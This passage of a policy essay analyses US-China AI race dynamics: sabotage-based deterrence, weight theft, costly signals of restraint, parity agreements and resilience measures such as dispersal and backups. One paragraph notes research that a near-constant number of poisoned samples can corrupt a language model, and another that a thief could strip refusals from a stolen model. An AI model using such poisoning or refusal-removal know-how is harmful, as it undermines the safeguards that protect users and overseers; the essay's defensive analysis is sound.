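Rehman and colleagues also object that a state which gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. Suppose the programme is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if the state stops it or loses it to sabotage. If the state thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding despite the sabotage, continuing is worth 0.3. The threat of sabotage will not deter it unless continuing also brings a penalty worth more than 0.3.

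Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could be useful even if it didn't stop the programme. A state might avoid the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, or have to spend money on protection instead of research. Both effects are plausible, but slowing or redirecting a race achieves less than deterring one. The objection is weaker if the rival offers to stop too, because the state that gives up its programme then no longer has to fear the rival's. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

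Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so the leader could keep taking steps that were each too small to justify an attack. The rival might not see the important steps at all, and its sabotage might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as a clear line, and add that a threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. Delaney gives the example of a Russian aircraft flying near NATO territory. Nobody has said exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot it down, but the possibility still makes Russia more careful.

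Some differences from nuclear deterrence don't count against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state might not know who attacked it, or might be unable to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by disabling the project, whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. This follows from MAIM being preventive.

A more serious problem is that the leader can threaten the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government's nuclear policy review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to accept sabotage more readily as they come to understand superintelligence, just as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. That could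 happen, but perhaps not before the first state tries a recursion.

The critics and supporters also disagree about how quickly a recursion would happen. David Abecassis, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, argues that it could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. If Abecassis is right, expected theft would not calm the rival much either, because a stolen copy could be far out of date before the rival had it running.

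RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is more pessimistic. It first models the race between the United States and China as a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that both sides carry out the sabotage that MAIM's supporters hope the threat alone will make unnecessary. Adding AGI-based "wonder weapons", repeated play or possible preemptive strikes makes the outcome even less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often makes cooperation easier.

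### How theft fits into the sabotage argument

Hendrycks and colleagues include stealing model weights among the actions a state might take to counter a competing AI project. Theft narrows the gap with the leader at less risk of war than most of the other actions, so a rival would probably try it before missiles. If the leader made theft impossible, the rival would have to choose between more dangerous actions and doing nothing.

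Both sides of the debate accept some version of this. Wildeford and Delaney say that superintelligence might not lead to world domination, partly because China could stay competitive by stealing American models even if its own companies fell behind. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia would be worse off than China because it could not expect to catch up through its own research.

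Delaney's estimates help show how much theft might matter. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If it does that too, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 25 per cent that all three happen, and about 17 per cent that China carries out the sabotage but the United States doesn't back down.

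Theft mainly affects the second estimate. Delaney says that if China can keep stealing American models far into an intelligence explosion, the gap may never become large and China may see no need to attack. He adds that a shortage of chips could keep China behind even if it had the same models. If expected theft lowered the second estimate to 30 per cent, the chance of sabotage without an American retreat would fall from about 17 to 8 per cent. If excellent security raised it to 80 per cent, the chance would rise to about 22 per cent. These changes are illustrative, and Delaney's own figures are personal judgements.

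Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM might therefore not want American developers to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker defences would let China see what the developers were doing and sabotage them by hacking instead of with missiles. But a developer can't easily leave its network open to one government and closed to everyone else, so weaker defences would also let in others who want the weights. Toner mentions North Korea and terrorist groups as reasons to improve security even if developers can't keep China out.

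A rival could therefore misread the leader's security measures. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state protects its AI projects against sabotage while refusing to negotiate or let others see its work, rivals will have ample evidence of its hostile intentions. But a developer that only wanted to keep out criminals might strengthen its networks in much the same way. The rival would need other evidence to tell whether the leader was protecting its property or preparing a bid for dominance.

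### What players did in a simulated race

RAND's role-playing exercise Two Moonshots, which Predd and colleagues describe running six times, put American players in the position of a state that feared losing the race. The players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it said amounted to AGI, and asked the government for support. The players had to recommend a response to the president.

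Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response and considered more seriously measures that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether an early lead in AGI would last.

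Stolen weights don't appear in the published findings, so the exercise didn't test the calming argument directly. The findings are still consistent with it, because a player who expected both countries to have the system soon would have had less reason to expect a lasting advantage from being first. But the players were Americans, and none of them had to decide what China would do if it found it could no longer steal American models.

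## Which policy answers which pressure?

The players in RAND's exercise disagreed about how aggressively the United States should respond. In a real crisis, officials might all agree that the government had to act quickly, but for different reasons.

### Three tests and an invented case

A government can find out which pressure it is under by imagining that one fact were different and asking whether it would still want to act early.

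- If the rival could never catch up, would the urge to act vanish? Then the motive is preventive.
- If all forces could survive an attack, would it vanish? Then the pressure is preemptive.
- If targets could never adapt, would it vanish? Then an exploitation window is closing.

Suppose the leader learns that its rival will probably steal the weights of the leader's best model within three months. The rival has recruited an employee of the developer, but the leader doesn't know which one. The leader's spies know of 40 secret flaws in the rival's networks, which they found with the same model. The rival has noticed the spies' activity and put its missile forces on alert. Four people ask the president to act immediately.

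The national security adviser wants to sabotage the rival's data centres so that it can't run the stolen model and catch up. A general wants to hit the rival's missiles on alert, because they could destroy the leader's missiles on the ground. The head of the spy agency wants to use the 40 flaws this month, because the rival will soon have a model that can find and repair them. The developer's chief executive wants to skip the last safety tests and start selling the model next week.

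| Proposal | If the rival could never catch up | If all forces could survive an attack | If targets could never adapt | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage the data centres | Urge vanishes | Urge remains | Urge remains | Preventive |
| Hit the missiles on alert | Urge remains | Urge vanishes | Urge remains | Preemptive |
| Use the flaws now | Urge remains | Urge remains | Urge vanishes | Exploitation window |
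| Skip the safety tests | Urge remains | Urge remains | Urge remains | None of these |

Each test changes one fact and keeps the rest of the case the same. In the test of the spy chief's reason, the rival steals the model and repairs its networks, but has so few chips that it never catches up overall. The spy chief would still be in a hurry to use the flaws in those networks before the rival repairs them. The general would still be in a hurry too, because the missiles on alert are dangerous today whether or not anyone steals the model.

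The chief executive wants to sell the model before an American competitor releases a similar one, and no agreement with the rival would slow her down. If she would wait once she knew the rival could never catch up, her reason for hurrying would be the same as the adviser's.

Sometimes either of two changes would remove the same urge, and the government can choose the easier one. Suppose the leader's air defences run on the model, and the general fears that the rival will use its copy to learn how to fool them. That fear would go away if the copy were useless to the rival, or if the air defences worked no matter what the rival learned. The second is easier to achieve, because it means replacing one model in the air defences, while the first means keeping the rival behind forever.

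The tests work only if officials answer them honestly. An adviser who has wanted to attack the rival for years has an obvious reason to cite the theft, but it is a pretext if he would still want the attack after all three changes.

### Promises from a state that will be stronger

The adviser fears what the rival will do once it is stronger. A promise from the rival would help if the adviser could believe it, but Fearon's commitment problem makes that hard. The rival also has difficulty believing the leader's promises, because the leader might use its AI to dominate everyone else before a theft takes place.

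In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the promise that the leader would have to make. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival ("trampling"), even if it could easily do so. They doubt that AI will give any state a decisive strategic advantage, but think an adversary that expected one might start a preventive war. Restraint is meant to benefit the United States by making such a war less likely.

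Talk is cheap, because an aggressive state would make the same promise as a restrained one. Patell and Guest therefore look at costly signals, which either reveal a state's intentions or change its incentives. They distinguish four kinds by when the state pays and whether its later conduct affects the price:

- Tying hands means making it expensive to break a promise later. A president might make a public pledge, for example, so that voters and allies would punish anyone who broke it.
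- Sunk costs are costs that the state pays now, whatever it does later.
- Installment costs also don't depend on what the state does, but it pays them later, like the upkeep of a foreign base.
- Reducible costs are costs that the state pays now and recovers if it keeps its promise, like a deposit.

Sunk costs fail to reassure the rival in Patell and Guest's model because an aggressive leader has more reason than a restrained one to avoid an early war. Suppose the leader would lose 3 in such a war, and trampling the rival later would be worth 10 to an aggressive leader but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 3 to reassure the rival and avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 13, because it would also get to trample the rival. A sunk cost would have to exceed 13 to rule out an aggressive leader, which is far more than a restrained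 leader would accept. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because a leader that keeps its promise avoids the penalty or gets its deposit back. In the example, the penalty or deposit would have to be worth at least 10 for even an aggressive leader to do better by keeping its word. The rival would then not need to know which kind of leader it faced.

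Powerful AI makes a penalty of that size hard to arrange. One difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that the penalty has to restrain the leader after AI has made it much stronger and richer. A deposit worth 5 per cent of the leader's annual output would be worth only 0.5 per cent if AI made its economy ten times larger. Other countries' disapproval would also matter less to a state that no longer needed them. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

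The type-shift problem is that intentions can change. A new president may be more aggressive, or the same one may become so as domination comes within reach. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, *c* the rival's loss from a preventive war, and *V* its loss from being trampled. The rival holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

If the rival would lose 2 from a war and 10 from being trampled, it will accept at most a 20 per cent chance that the leader changes. With a 5 per cent chance each year, the cumulative chance is about 19 per cent after four years and 23 per cent after five. The promise would therefore prevent a war if the leader gained its advantage within four years, but not if it took five.

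This version assumes that the leader is certain to gain the advantage. The rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the leader will get it, or that the leader would use it for trampling. If the rival puts the first two chances at 60 per cent each and the third at 80 per cent, its chance of being trampled is about 29 per cent, which is high enough for war in the example. If the leader's signals reduced the third chance to 50 per cent, the total would fall to 18 per cent and the rival would wait. Patell and Guest rest much of their case on the point that a promise can prevent a war even if nobody fully believes it. The threshold for war would be much higher than 20 per cent if the war were likely to become nuclear.

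### Making domination impossible

A leader could also try to remove its own ability to trample anyone. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The leader might build AI systems that can't design decisive weapons, or that refuse to even when their owner asks.

Nobody knows how to build such a guarantee reliably. Developers can't yet ensure that a model always refuses a given kind of request, and a model that refuses to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that help others build them, or help train a successor without the restriction. The rival would have to verify that every American system it knew about was safe and that the United States had no secret ones. Checking for secret systems might mean tracking much of the country's computing power.

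Expected theft weakens a guarantee that depends on the model's refusals, because a rival that stole the model could remove them from its copy, leaving only the leader restrained. Patell and Guest note that the leader would also have to show that nobody had altered its own model since the rival inspected it.

Patell and Guest think the United States could start by combining several weaker measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and diplomats could keep renewing the promise, which would help a little with the type-shift problem.

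Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. A law with those limits could miss an AI-enabled attack, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

Their more speculative proposals would be harder to evade. In one, the United States would put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could leave this reducible cost in place indefinitely because it could still use the chips. It might be able to take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

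Another proposal is for weapons that work only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would need to detect whether an attack had really begun, and both its owner and the enemy would have reasons to feed it false information. A missile that disabled itself on entering the rival's airspace would have a simpler task, since it would only need to determine its own position. Either kind would reassure the rival only if the rival could check that the leader hadn't kept enough ordinary weapons for an attack.

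All these measures address the rival's preventive motive. To address the adviser's motive, the rival would have to accept similar limits on what it did with the stolen model. A thief would probably find it especially hard to make a believable promise, because it would first have to admit having the model. Patell and Guest leave to later research how their ideas would apply to other countries.

### Parity and shared access

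The two states could instead agree that neither will get far ahead. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) uses a two-stage game to study when such an agreement would last. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, it chooses to comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

International restraint requires domestic oversight, because a government can't prove that it is complying if it doesn't know what its own companies are doing. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but not by a state that mainly wants to reach AGI first. Deterring that state requires detection and punishment, which lose their deterrent effect when AGI seems close.

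Suppose cheating brings an immediate gain of 2. The other side needs two months to notice, then imposes a penalty of 0.5 a month until AGI arrives. If AGI is 12 months away, the penalties add up to 5, which outweighs the gain. If it is 5 months away, they add up to only 1.5, so cheating is worthwhile. RAND concludes that only consequences that last beyond the arrival of AGI might still deter cheating that late. It recommends agreeing on them early, while ordinary punishment still works.

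Shared access would avoid some of this difficulty, because a rival given a copy of the leader's weights would have the model at once and wouldn't have to trust a promise about the future. At Reykjavik in 1986, President Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union once they existed. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take the offer seriously when the United States wouldn't even share dairy equipment.

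In the hypothetical case, the leader would give up only about three months of its lead by handing over the model. But a rival that expected to steal the model anyway would offer little in return, and it would still be weaker than the leader because it has fewer chips. Interface access would be safer for the leader but worth less to the rival, because the leader could cut it off in a crisis.

The two states may more easily agree to keep the model away from everyone else. RAND's game-theoretic study of the race predicted mutual sabotage, but it also has a version with shared dangers, such as misuse and proliferation, that could give the rivals a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. A rival that had stolen the weights would have as much reason as the leader to keep them from terrorists.

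### Making a first strike less useful

None of this would satisfy the general, who fears what the leader could lose in the first hour of a war. The remedy is to protect whatever the leader would need to fight back.

A developer can back up the weights in several secure places within days, and should do the same with clean training data. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) mentions research which found that the number of bad samples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant however large the training set is. An intruder might therefore need to alter only a tiny part of a very large training set.

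Dispersing the chips takes much longer. One site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. Suppose the leader splits a site like this into ten, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying any site it aims at. If the attacker can aim at all ten, a tenth of the chips will survive on average, the same as with a single site, but the chance of losing everything falls from 90 to about 35 per cent. If the attacker has enough missiles for only five sites, more than half of the chips will survive on average.

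The leader can't disperse its chips to older data centres designed for less demanding equipment without rebuilding those centres. According to Help Net Security, a rack of AI chips consumes between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. Dispersal therefore wouldn't help a leader with three months to prepare.

Keeping AI out of nuclear command matters more, because a nuclear force that could be disabled by fooling one model would give a rival a reason to attack. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) calls the agreement modest but a possible foundation for others. Even under the agreement, an officer who makes the final decision may still rely on an AI system to detect incoming missiles.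 If a rival might have a copy of that system, the country using it also needs warning sensors that work without it.

Crisis channels reduce the suspicion that an attack is coming. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963, after messages between them had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. In Schelling's game, a message that lowered the expected chance of attack from 0.6 to 0.4 would make waiting the better choice. But a state about to attack would also send calming messages, so the leader would do better to announce something the rival could check, such as the return of its bombers to their home bases.

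A communication channel also works only if both governments use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Forces that can survive a first strike are therefore more reliable protection than a channel, because they work even when the other side refuses to talk.

### Repairing flaws before a thief can use them

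The spy chief is in a hurry because of 40 specific flaws. If some of them are also in software the leader's own country uses, the expected theft is a reason to repair them as well as to exploit them.

Suppose the leader gains 4 from keeping one of these shared flaws secret but would lose 6 if the rival attacked through it. With a 20 per cent chance that the rival will find and use the flaw, the leader's expected net gain from secrecy is 4 − (0.2 × 6) = 2.8. If a stolen model would raise that chance to 80 per cent, the expected net gain becomes 4 − (0.8 × 6) = −0.8. The leader should then tell the software's maker, preferably before the theft, because users need time to install the repair.

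Giving defenders first access to the model applies the same idea to flaws that nobody has found yet. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, though thousands of the flaws it reported were still open seven months later. Three months would probably be enough to repair a short list of serious flaws, but not every flaw a stolen copy could find.

In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, argues that AI is already changing how states attack and defend software, and that its progress is continuous and uneven. If so, repair has to start well before anyone expects a particular theft. Governments may be tempted to wait for a more dramatic moment, and Danzig says that people partly excuse the present passivity by assuming that AGI will change everything.

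Repairing its own software doesn't help the leader with flaws that exist only in the rival's software, so the spy chief still has a reason to hurry. The leader could relieve some of that pressure by developing other ways into the same networks, such as human sources, because the rival couldn't find those by running the model.

### Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium

Two proposals from RAND researchers combine several of these remedies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI. They say their strategy is a plan neither to win the race nor to slow it down. Its two main parts are making the American AI industry and everything it depends on more resilient, and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

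The name comes from nuclear strategy, where a country that could ride out an attack didn't have to respond at once. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller compares the intended change to the shift from the 1950s to the late 1960s, when nuclear forces became more survivable and crises less intense. Frelinger adds that this shift made the system more forgiving of mistakes.

Rideout mainly addresses preemptive pressure. It could also weaken the leader's preventive motive, because a country that can counter its rival's new weapons has less to fear from falling behind. In the earlier example of a leader expecting theft, the theft would lower the leader's chance of winning by 0.3. If countermeasures reduced that drop to 0.1, the probability of theft needed to justify an attack would roughly triple. Resilience would not reassure the rival, though, because it doesn't limit what the leader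 might do with AGI.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes replacing mutual assured AI malfunction with an approach he calls Resilient Equilibrium, which includes reassurance. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also thinks the supporters of sabotage have misunderstood the Cold War. In his view, peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and a standing threat to attack first would have undermined it.

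The four parts of his proposal address different pressures. To reduce preventive motives, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would show restraint in using new capabilities, while the United States would keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Better intelligence about the rival's progress would make both preventive and preemptive attacks based on a false alarm less likely.

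The fourth part is resilience, which Mazarr considers the most important. Hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities would reduce the pressure to preempt. He also wants much stronger cybersecurity across society, which would close many exploitation windows.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps and at different times in different fields, so no country could come to dominate in a single moment. If he is right, both states will have time to adjust, and neither will have much reason to break its promise. If one of them made a sudden leap, the promise would be under the most strain when it was most needed. He accepts that a single clear threshold could change the situation.

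A promise not to attack AI programmes might also not cover theft. The rival could steal the leader's weights without damaging anything and say it had kept its word. In the invented case, the promise would stop the adviser's sabotage, but he would still have his reason for wanting it unless the two states agreed to treat theft as a violation too.

Other American analysts still want the option of an attack. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the former national security official Jacob Stokes suggests that if China reached AGI first, the United States should try infiltration or cyberattacks, with missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. This is a way of acting on a preventive motive, and it would give China a reason to fear an American attack.

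### Where the remedies conflict

| Pressure | Cause | Sign | Remedy | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive motive | The rival's relative power is growing | Officials talk about the balance of power in a year or more | Credible limits on the use of power, agreed parity, shared access | Inspections can expose secrets, and shared weights can spread |
| Preemptive pressure | Striking first is much better than being struck first | Forces go on alert, and officials talk about hours or days | Backups, dispersal, AI kept out of nuclear command, crisis channels | More places to guard, and hidden sites that are hard to inspect |
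| Closing exploitation window | Targets can adapt to a capability | Officials worry about losing a particular tool | Early repair, first access for defenders | The leader loses the tool as well |

Dispersal makes the weights harder to keep secret, because every site that runs the model needs a copy. If each site has an independent 2 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, ten sites have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one. The leader can reduce the risk by storing encrypted backups that need a separate key to run, and by sending working copies to the spare sites only in an emergency.

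Building data centres abroad adds political and military risks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Help Net Security reports that Iran threatened a $30 billion data centre in the United Arab Emirates in 2026, though no strike on it followed.

Hiding data centres, which Mazarr suggests, also makes it harder for the leader to prove restraint. A rival can't verify that the leader has no secret AI systems if the leader is concealing the places where it could run them. The registers of computing power that RAND recommends would help with verification, but an attacker could also use them to choose targets. The leader could let inspectors see a site without letting them copy anything, and RAND recommends investing in technology for this. But the leader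 can't rely on secrecy to protect a site from missiles once it has shown the site to the rival, so it would need other protection, such as air defences.

Some guarantees of restraint would even create a new reason to strike first. One of Patell and Guest's speculative ideas is a switch that would automatically cut the power to important military data centres if the United States launched a first strike. A rival that could forge evidence of such a strike could trigger the switch, then attack while the data centres were down. Patell and Guest also suggest a smaller step, giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons derived from AI, but warn that the new rules could reveal that such weapons were coming.

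Stronger security for the weights gives the leader more time and less reason to hurry. But it may frighten a rival that had expected to steal them, because the rival would have to trust the leader for longer. Suppose again that the leader has a 5 per cent chance each year of turning aggressive. If the rival expects to have a copy in three months, the chance that the leader turns aggressive before then is a little over 1 per cent. If better security means the rival needs two years to build its own model, the chance is almost 10 per cent. A leader that improves its security therefore needs believable promises more than one that expects to lose its weights soon.

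Repairing flaws takes a weapon away from the leader, and the spy chief will object. But it improves stability if the flaws are in networks that carry the rival's military orders. A rival that found and repaired them would have less reason to fear that a cyberattack could disable its forces, and so less reason to keep its missiles on alert.

Policy packages can contain similar conflicts. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for better verification, resilience and diplomacy, but also for extending the American lead over China. They argue that a longer lead would allow more time to manage risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. But China would also face a larger shift in power, which would strengthen the motive to act early that diplomacy is meant to weaken. Extending the lead is compatible with diplomacy only if the United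 States is willing to give up part of that lead in return for an agreement, and China believes that it will.

In three months, the leader in the invented case can make backups, replace the model in its air defences and start repairing shared flaws without anyone's permission. It can also stop the probing that led the rival to put its missiles on alert, and tell the rival it has stopped. But an agreement on parity needs inspectors, oversight of companies and some trust, and the two states couldn't create any of these by the deadline. Before the theft, therefore, the leader can do least about the adviser's fear of decline.
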